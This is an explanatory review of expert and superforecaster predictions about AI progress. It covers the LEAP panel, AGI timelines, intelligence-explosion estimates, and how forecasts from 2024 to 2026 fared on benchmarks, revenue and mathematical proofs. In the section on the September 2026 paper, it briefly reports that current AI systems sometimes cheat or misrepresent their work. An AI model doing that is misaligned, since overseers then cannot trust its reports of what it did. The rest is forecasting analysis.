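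Company researchers told Field and colleagues that they had watched progress from the inside and had seen earlier arguments that it would slow turn out to be wrong. Their managers encouraged discussion of self-improving AI. Academics described a culture in which criticism is rewarded and people remember decades of broken promises about AI, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies, which have a financial reason to exaggerate. The interviews can't show which of these influences matters most, or which group is right.

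Outsiders may find it harder to judge these systems in future. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. Two common reasons given for keeping them internal were that a public model would help competitors and that serving customers would use computing power needed for research.

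Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 of them, about one in seven, took part. They found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, and others through papers and workshops on closely related subjects. The proportions are therefore weak evidence about the views of AI researchers as a whole, most of whom have probably thought less about the question.

### LEAP's questions on AI research

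In the fourth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, experts forecast measures that might change early if AI began to accelerate AI research. One measure was the share of problems the best AI system could solve in the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

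This was a large error, but a commenter on the institute's article pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. Programming problems with known answers are also a small part of AI research.

The panel's other forecasts suggest gradual change. The median expert expected the value of leading AI companies per employee to rise from $14.2 million in 2025 to $20 million at the end of 2030, or about 7% a year. One might expect a much steeper rise if AI were about to replace most of these companies' researchers, although investors could already have included some of that in the 2025 figure. Experts also expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts in 2030. Assuming a fixed stock of chips helps isolate the effect of software, but forecasters expect the stock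 to grow. More chips would ease the shortage of computing power for experiments and make an explosion more likely.

### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues wrote the most prominent recent assessment. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. They conclude that one is possible, without giving a probability, and that governments should prepare urgently.

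Chan and colleagues' strongest evidence is that AI already does much of the work of developing AI. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If METR's recent trend continues, by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects lasting several months. The Anthropic figures are self-reported and measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. Chan and colleagues also note that current systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete.

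They estimate the size of a future AI workforce from OpenAI's computing power, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power than today's models. The first such systems might need to generate many more tokens for each problem, which would make the workforce far smaller.

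To calculate how fast an explosion would be, Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software would then take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas Tadepalli, like Whitfill and Wu, assumes that λ cannot exceed 1. With the same *r* but a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration would take nearly two years. The conclusion would still hold, but it would depend much more on *r* staying near 1.4 and on nothing else holding research back.

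Chan and colleagues say they have little evidence on those other limits. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, citing Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results. They have no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate, and no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. After 2028, the supply of text on the internet is on course to be too small to sustain even the current pace of improvement. AI can generate its own training data in subjects where a computer can check the answers, including much of AI research, but this may work less well in biology, where tests are slow and expensive. The growth equation is based on industries that grew by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether it holds for much faster growth.

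According to the paper, AI in September 2026 had not yet raised productivity enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, though newer systems were probably getting close. Some authors, including Eth and Davidson, have worked on these models for years, so the paper is not an independent check on their earlier estimates. Some authors work at AI companies, so they know the technology well but also have a stake in how people see it.

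AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. To estimate *r* properly, researchers need to know how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Companies publish some figures voluntarily, but choose different measures and leave out important ones. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making standard reports compulsory. Tadepalli thinks the most useful addition would be better measurements of how quickly the leading models are becoming more efficient.

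## The monthly expert panel begun in 2025

Most of the forecasts so far came from people who answered once, or a few times over several months. LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, began in June 2025 and asks its members new questions about once a month. The institute repeats some questions later and plans to continue the panel for at least three years.

Surveying the same people again can reveal changes that a comparison of separate samples would miss, as an earlier study had shown. *Forecasting AI Progress* surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019. Those contacted for the first time gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, which was not significantly different from the 2016 survey's result. But those who had also answered in 2016 moved their 50% date from 2062 to 2076.

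### How the panel works

Murphy and colleagues, who designed LEAP, wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, people who had written top-rated conference papers, prominent economists, staff of leading AI companies, and researchers at institutions that work on AI policy, such as Brookings and RAND. They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI. In total, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

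The full lists had about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people (7%) took part. Most of the other experts presumably joined because someone already invited had recommended them, which LEAP allowed if they had enough citations or met the usual criteria. The organisers invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 of them (90%) took part. The panel also includes 1,400 members of the American public. Most of them had worked on the institute's earlier projects, so they are probably more used to forecasting than the average person.

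Each survey has five or six questions. Panellists usually give three forecasts for an uncertain quantity: a low one that they think the true value has a 25% chance of falling below, a middle one, and a high one that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the typical expert's forecasts were 9%, 18% and 28%. Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing.

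The institute pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year, and members of the public $8 per survey. It also awards prizes for accuracy and for the best explanations. Superforecasters spend 90 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as the experts' 44.

Of the experts who replied, about 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and only 8% worked at a top AI company, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by weighting the answers. Adjusting for effective altruism alone would give each answer from someone with ties to it half the normal weight (14/28), and adjusting for employer alone would give each answer from a top company's employee 2.25 times the normal weight (18/8). The actual procedure balances several characteristics at once, including age, experience and continent.

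Weighting hardly changed the main results, but it can't correct for differences that nobody measured. If the company employees who declined were the ones who knew most about unreleased models, giving their colleagues extra weight would not replace what they knew.

The other common problem with panels is that participants drop out. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, but by only 4% between the second and third.

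LEAP shows panellists past data for many questions, which saves them time but can influence their forecasts. For the question about work hours, they saw a current figure of 2%, taken from an early version of a paper. The revised version implies about 4.1%. The experts' forecast of 18% was nine times the figure they saw, but only about four times the revised one. Murphy and colleagues also dropped a question about AI in school lessons because so many panellists had misunderstood it.

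### The same question nine months later

In summer 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("of the century") and agriculture is at level 9 ("of the millennium"). Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

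Each panellist divides 100% among the levels. Someone who gives 20% to level 7, 50% to level 8 and 30% to level 9 has a mean of (0.20 × 7) + (0.50 × 8) + (0.30 × 9), or 8.1. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the means of people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
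| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts' increase is equivalent to each of them moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from level 7 to level 8.

New recruits cannot explain these increases, because the same people answered both times. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than a level, and 11% went down by more than a level. Two separate surveys could have found the same small rise in the average, but not these individual changes.

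Being on the panel may change people's opinions, because panellists think about AI every month and can compare their forecasts with everyone else's when the institute publishes results. This might be one reason why the gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17. People who stay for nine months may also be more interested in AI than those who leave. The average treats every step on the scale as equal, although the step from credit cards to electricity is not the same size as the step from agriculture to the rise of humans.

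### Experts, the public and company leaders

On most questions in the first three surveys, experts expected faster change than the public did. The experts' median forecast was that 18% of work hours would be AI-assisted in 2030, while the public's was 10%. Experts gave a 32% chance that AI would be at least a "technology of the millennium" by 2040, and the public gave 22%.

The forecasts of experts and the public nevertheless overlap a great deal. Murphy and colleagues compared randomly chosen experts with randomly chosen members of the public. Their result implies that the expert forecast faster progress in about 58 of every 100 pairs, where 50 would mean no difference. A quarter of the experts expected AI to assist 9% of work hours or less, which is below the public's median forecast.

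Superforecasters largely agreed with experts in 2025 but expected slightly less progress. By spring 2026, they expected faster progress than experts on at least one question. Asked when AI would complete software tasks of at least eight hours with 80% success, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

Differences between computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. This is unexpected, since economists have a reputation for scepticism about AI and company staff for enthusiasm. Field and colleagues had also found company researchers more confident than academics about automating AI research. The LEAP result covers a wider range of subjects, so the groups could still disagree about automating AI research. Moderate differences are also hard to detect between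 groups of about 70 to 120 people who disagree widely among themselves. A separate survey by Karger and colleagues did find that economists and AI experts disagreed about long-run growth under rapid AI progress.

The panel disagreed most with the heads of the leading AI companies, who had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Most of the panel expected it later. However, the company heads used their own definitions instead of answering LEAP's questions, and they have a financial interest in high expectations. Murphy and colleagues also relied partly on a survey question whose results they had described incorrectly.

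### The disputed scenario question

The first LEAP survey included the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. Panellists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues at first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress.

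A share of votes is a different quantity from a probability. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it isn't, she still expects 15% to choose it, because people will judge the same events differently. The share she should expect is

(0.20 × 90%) + (0.80 × 15%) = 30%

She would therefore answer 30%, although her probability is 20%. Someone else might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, so he would answer 25%.

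The pseudonymous writer titotal worked through a similar example in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and credited another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing the mistake. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share. If all the experts had made the same assumptions about the panel as the woman in the example, their 23% would correspond to a probability of only about 11%.

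But many of them probably did not reason this way. One superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had given his own probability. titotal thinks others did the same, because the question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what panellists had to estimate. The published averages therefore probably mix expected shares with probabilities, and nobody can separate the two.

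The institute corrected its report to describe the 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question, arguing that a vote in 2030 can settle it, whereas people may never agree on which scenario "really" happened. It also pointed out that its main findings rest on several pieces of evidence. Both points are reasonable, but they don't make the 23% usable as a probability. titotal suggested also asking panellists for their own probabilities, so that researchers could score the forecasts of the vote and still learn what people believed.

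Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress. It includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while the forecasting platform Metaculus put the arrival of a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. A panellist who expected very little progress would still have to treat "slow" as the best match, so the 28% covers everything from near-stagnation to AI that many people would find impressive.

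### The forecast for AGI

In spring 2026 the institute asked about AGI in a way that avoids part of this problem. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this, assuming it happens. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (better than nine in ten of their colleagues, by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
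- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The answers this time are probabilities, but of how a vote will turn out. A panellist who expects the others to be too easily impressed should name an earlier year than the one in which she thinks AGI will arrive. The vote may also never take place, since the institute has promised only three years of surveys and most of the forecasts are for dates decades after that.

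The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. If a majority does agree, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Multiplying it by the 80% chance of AGI before 2100 gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50/0.80). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so the date is probably in the late 2050s. The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039. These results are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

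### Dates from different surveys

The LEAP date falls between the two dates that Portfolio reported from the latest AI Impacts survey. A smaller, more recent poll by the news site Cybernews produced much earlier dates, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

| What has to happen | Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Researchers who had published at six leading AI venues | December 2024 | 50% chance by 2042 |
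| Full automation of labour: machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | The same survey | December 2024 | 50% chance by 2098 |
| AGI: a product outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at most non-physical work, and most of the panel agrees that it does | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| The same | LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
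| AGI: a system does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | 22% say it already exists; another 44% expect it within five years |

AGI as LEAP defines it should be easier to build than HLMI, because it needn't do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and can cost five times as much as a person. Machines that met the standard for HLMI would also meet nearly all of LEAP's definition. A single group of consistent forecasters would therefore probably expect AGI first. Yet the LEAP date is eight years later than the HLMI date, or about 15 years later without the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100.

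Several differences between the surveys could explain this. LEAP requires a product on the market and a majority vote, while the HLMI question is only about feasibility and, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes, rules out major disruption to science. AI Impacts reports an average and LEAP a median. LEAP's definition also mentions "every" non-physical occupation, and AI Impacts respondents gave much later dates when asked about occupations. LEAP's panel includes economists and policy specialists who would not be in a survey of AI authors. The published figures do not show how much each difference contributes.

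The Cybernews poll has the loosest definition and the earliest dates. Nearly 47% of its respondents roughly agreed with the company leaders, saying that AGI already existed or would within two years. But a small online poll in which people choose from a list of time ranges is weak evidence about the whole field. About 66% thought that AGI existed or would arrive within five years, and 52% thought that it required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have given both answers, which is an odd combination. They may expect a breakthrough very soon, or they may not have thought much about how the two questions were related.

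The definition, the respondents and the method all changed between the forecast that gave 2042 and the later one that gave 2050, so these dates cannot show whether experts became more or less cautious between the end of 2024 and 2026. The same experts raised their forecasts when they were asked again about AI's importance, which is better evidence of a change. But that question was about the size of AI's effects by 2040, and an expert could raise that forecast without changing their date for AGI.

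## How forecasts made from 2024 to 2026 compared with events

Most forecasts of when AGI will arrive cannot be scored yet, but many forecasts made since late 2024 covered only the next year or two. Most of these were too low for the growth of AI's test scores and AI companies' revenue, and the largest errors were in mathematics. Forecasts of AI's effects on public opinion and ordinary work were more often too high.

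The table compares some of these forecasts with events. The results of a survey by AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, come from Epoch AI. Most of the LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute or from Todd, who was a member of the panel. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Annualised revenue is a company's current revenue scaled up to a full year.

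| Question | Asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents 40% | 40.7% |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | August 2025 | Todd 32%; most of the LEAP panel lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | November–December 2025 | Experts 14% | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
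| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Before July 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
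| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents 2% | About 0.6% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | December 2024 | AI researchers 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | August–September 2025 | Experts 20.4%, superforecasters 20.5% | Proofs in September and November 2026; no official recognition yet |
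| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Early 2026 | Superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2033 | Statistical tie by July 2026 |

The 33% for LiveCodeBench Pro comes from the Forecasting Research Institute and the 53% from Todd. The two figures differ by only three problems out of 15. Some forecasters had expected much faster progress than the median, including a quarter of the superforecasters, who forecast at least 60% by 2030.

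The time-horizon forecasts were nearly out of date before the survey closed. When it opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, already more than the public expected by the end of the year. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought his forecast was on track.

### The AI Digest survey

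The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey were mostly readers of its newsletter or its posts on X. About three-quarters had some experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Such a group seems especially likely to expect too much of AI.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
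|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI concluded that the median forecasts were mostly right about benchmarks. This is generous for OSWorld, because Epoch AI called that forecast fairly close when it believed the best score was 66.3%, and the later correction to 72.6% doubled the error. The forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, partly because respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. But AI did worse than expected on SWE-bench Verified.

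The revenue forecast was about half the actual figure. AI Digest had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct total at the end of that year was around $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, whereas it grew 4.8-fold. With the correct starting figure, they would still have forecast at most about $19 billion.

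The forecasts overestimated public attention to AI. In late 2024, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast for a year later was 2%, and a few forecasters expected more than 5% because of job losses and worries about safety. The figure rose only to about 0.6%.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, though respondents had given that only a 30% chance. Many had doubted that AI would soon give non-experts meaningful help in making such weapons.

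The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the group was about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for HLMI, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. There is good reason to be cautious about this inference, because people in the survey who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as accurately as those who expected it sooner. Someone can forecast benchmark scores well and still think the scores are weak evidence of how close AI is to doing every job.

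### Mathematics

In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. That is 12 years after the survey's date for HLMI. As in 2023, researchers gave a later date for one difficult task than for all tasks together.

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance of this by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave a chance of 50% or more and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, a tenth gave 95% or more and another tenth gave 10% or less.

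Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, within "a year or year and a half". They also pointed to AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and argued that mathematics suits AI because its results can be checked. Those with low forecasts replied that a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon using known techniques, while a Millennium problem can occupy a mathematician for a whole career. Several thought that current kinds of AI could not produce the new concepts required. Mathematicians had also solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

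The question's rules also lowered the forecasts. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2% for 2027 almost entirely because of the two-year wait. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, mainly because of Hassabis's statement.

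The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", even though AI solved such problems in 2026. An expert who said 10% would then get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, whether they chose that number because of the waiting period or because they believed AI was decades from solving any such problem.

Forecasts without this delay were also far too low. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Todd's own forecast was 7% by December 2027. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast of 17 people was December 2035, but the question was stricter, requiring AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to expect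 quick success, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. On 6 October it announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards proving the full Riemann hypothesis. That famous conjecture, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, describes a pattern in the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model.

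The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Mathematicians using AI had already solved hundreds of other long-standing problems since September. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the same day as the Riemann proof.

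Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude then made technical advances involving some mathematics beyond his command. This seems to meet LEAP's "solve or substantially assist" criterion, but not Metaculus's requirement that AI work independently. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize, because it wrote the rules before anyone expected AI to solve such problems. LEAP also requires a panel of five mathematicians to agree that the AI's contribution probably could not have been produced without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo's separate 900-page proof, drafted without AI, is unfinished but could complicate that judgement.

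Someone with a median date of 2054, 30 years away, who sees the same chance of a solution in every year should give the first two years about 4.5%. One surprise of that size proves little about a forecaster, but forecasters did not update nearly enough as evidence arrived. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, that one week before the proof forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035. OpenAI's results on Navier–Stokes and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis were public by that point.

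Todd says he was wrong because he had expected AI to take longer to master FrontierMath, and had thought there would be a long gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having original insights. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many ideas that people had "toyed with" but never put together. If an AI system can combine known ideas persistently enough, it may not need the kind of breakthrough that LEAP's sceptics had in mind, which could explain why the gap was short. *Understanding AI* cautions that this ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work.

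### Which forecasters came closest

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that if company heads said something would happen in six months, a good forecast was six to 18 months.

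The record of superforecasters is less clear than this ranking implies. They expected slower progress than experts in the 2022 tournament, but in LEAP the two groups gave almost identical forecasts for the Millennium problems. By spring 2026 the superforecasters expected slightly longer time horizons than the experts, and they gave the earliest date for AI to overtake superforecasters. They seem to have adjusted faster than the experts, though both groups were still too cautious.

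Hassabis's statement fits Todd's rule well. A year and a half from January 2025 was mid-2026, and OpenAI, rather than his company, produced the Navier–Stokes solution that September. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of extremely rapid progress, also did better than many readers expected. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

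AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 well-known forecasts, five of which had been settled by September. The only one it counts as a success is Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It marks three predictions by company leaders as missed. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

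These verdicts conflict with Todd's less than they seem to. The site grades each prediction as right or wrong at its deadline, so an event that happens a year late counts the same as one that never happens. By May 2026 AI was writing more than 80% of approved code at Anthropic, so Amodei's forecast looks early for his own company and much too early for the world. Musk's forecast is harder to excuse as a short delay. The site also selects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most of what company leaders say.

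Whether a forecast is judged right or wrong can depend on the test. The fourth failure listed on the site is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The site's evidence is the number of radiologists, which rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase shows that AI had not replaced radiologists, but not whether it could read some scans better than they could.

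The same problem affects the judgement that forecasts were too slow, which rests mainly on benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Naam compares forecasts with work inside AI companies and finds that the forecasts were too fast. At OpenAI, the length of research task that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated AI's ability to do useful research, although it underestimated revenue.

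Checking forecasts before their deadlines also overstates the share that were too low. A forecast of the best score on a test in 2030 can be proved too low in 2026 if a score passes it, but it can't be proved too high until 2030. A count made now therefore leaves out unresolved forecasts that may turn out to be too high. The errors for 2025 and 2026 were large, but there is reason to expect a more mixed record later.

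### Reading a curve as a straight line

Todd also describes a technical mistake that made his early forecasts too low. Test scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so steady progress usually follows an S-shaped logistic curve, with scores rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. On this curve, the odds of success, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, grow at a steady rate.

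Suppose a system scores 2% and its odds double every few months. Its score soon reaches 4%, and someone might then expect two more points in each later period:

| Periods after the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds double each period | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% | 72% | 84% |
| Two points each period | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 18% |

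The two forecasts are hard to tell apart for the first few periods, when forecasters are most likely to be looking at a new test. By the eighth period they differ by 66 percentage points. At low scores, doubling from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as doubling from 10% to 20%, and more than a rise from 10% to 12%.

The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Continuing to gain about 39 points a year would have brought it to about 70% by September 2026. The odds of a correct answer had doubled about five times in that year, and continuing at that rate would have brought the score to about 90%. The actual score was 94%.

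Forecasters still need judgement after choosing the right curve. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on FrontierMath while the AI Digest survey was still open, and someone who measured the year's progress from that score would have forecast roughly 55% for September 2026 by either method. Todd's second mistake of this kind concerned the speed-up in progress in 2024. He was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

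The logistic curve flattens near the top of the scale, where each doubling of the odds adds fewer points. Some AI Digest respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to climb quickly to about 90% because they thought the scores were on the steep part of the curve. The odds would have had to almost triple to get from o3's 71.7% to the median forecast of 88%, but they rose by about two-thirds.

### AI systems as forecasters

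AI's progress at forecasting also surprised forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI systems and superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems answer newer questions, so the institute adjusts all Brier scores for question difficulty.

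*AIA Forecaster* reported in November 2025 that its system was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on this benchmark. But the superforecasters still led the institute's own leaderboard in early 2026, by 0.017 Brier points over the best AI systems. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that AI had improved by 0.015 points in the previous year. If that rate continued, AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

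LEAP's panellists expected AI to take longer to beat the human score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to calling the superforecasters optimistic about AI. Many of them thought the benchmark would be easier to beat than real human forecasters, partly because so many AI systems are tested that one might beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

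In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The remaining difference between it and the superforecasters was small enough to arise easily by chance (*p* = 0.41). It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

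A statistical tie does not prove equal skill, since a comparison with much random variation can miss a real difference. LEAP also asked when AI would beat the human score, which a tie does not do. AI still reached parity about four months before the date given by Bastani and colleagues' simple extrapolation, and well before most panellists would have expected.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) makes three main objections:

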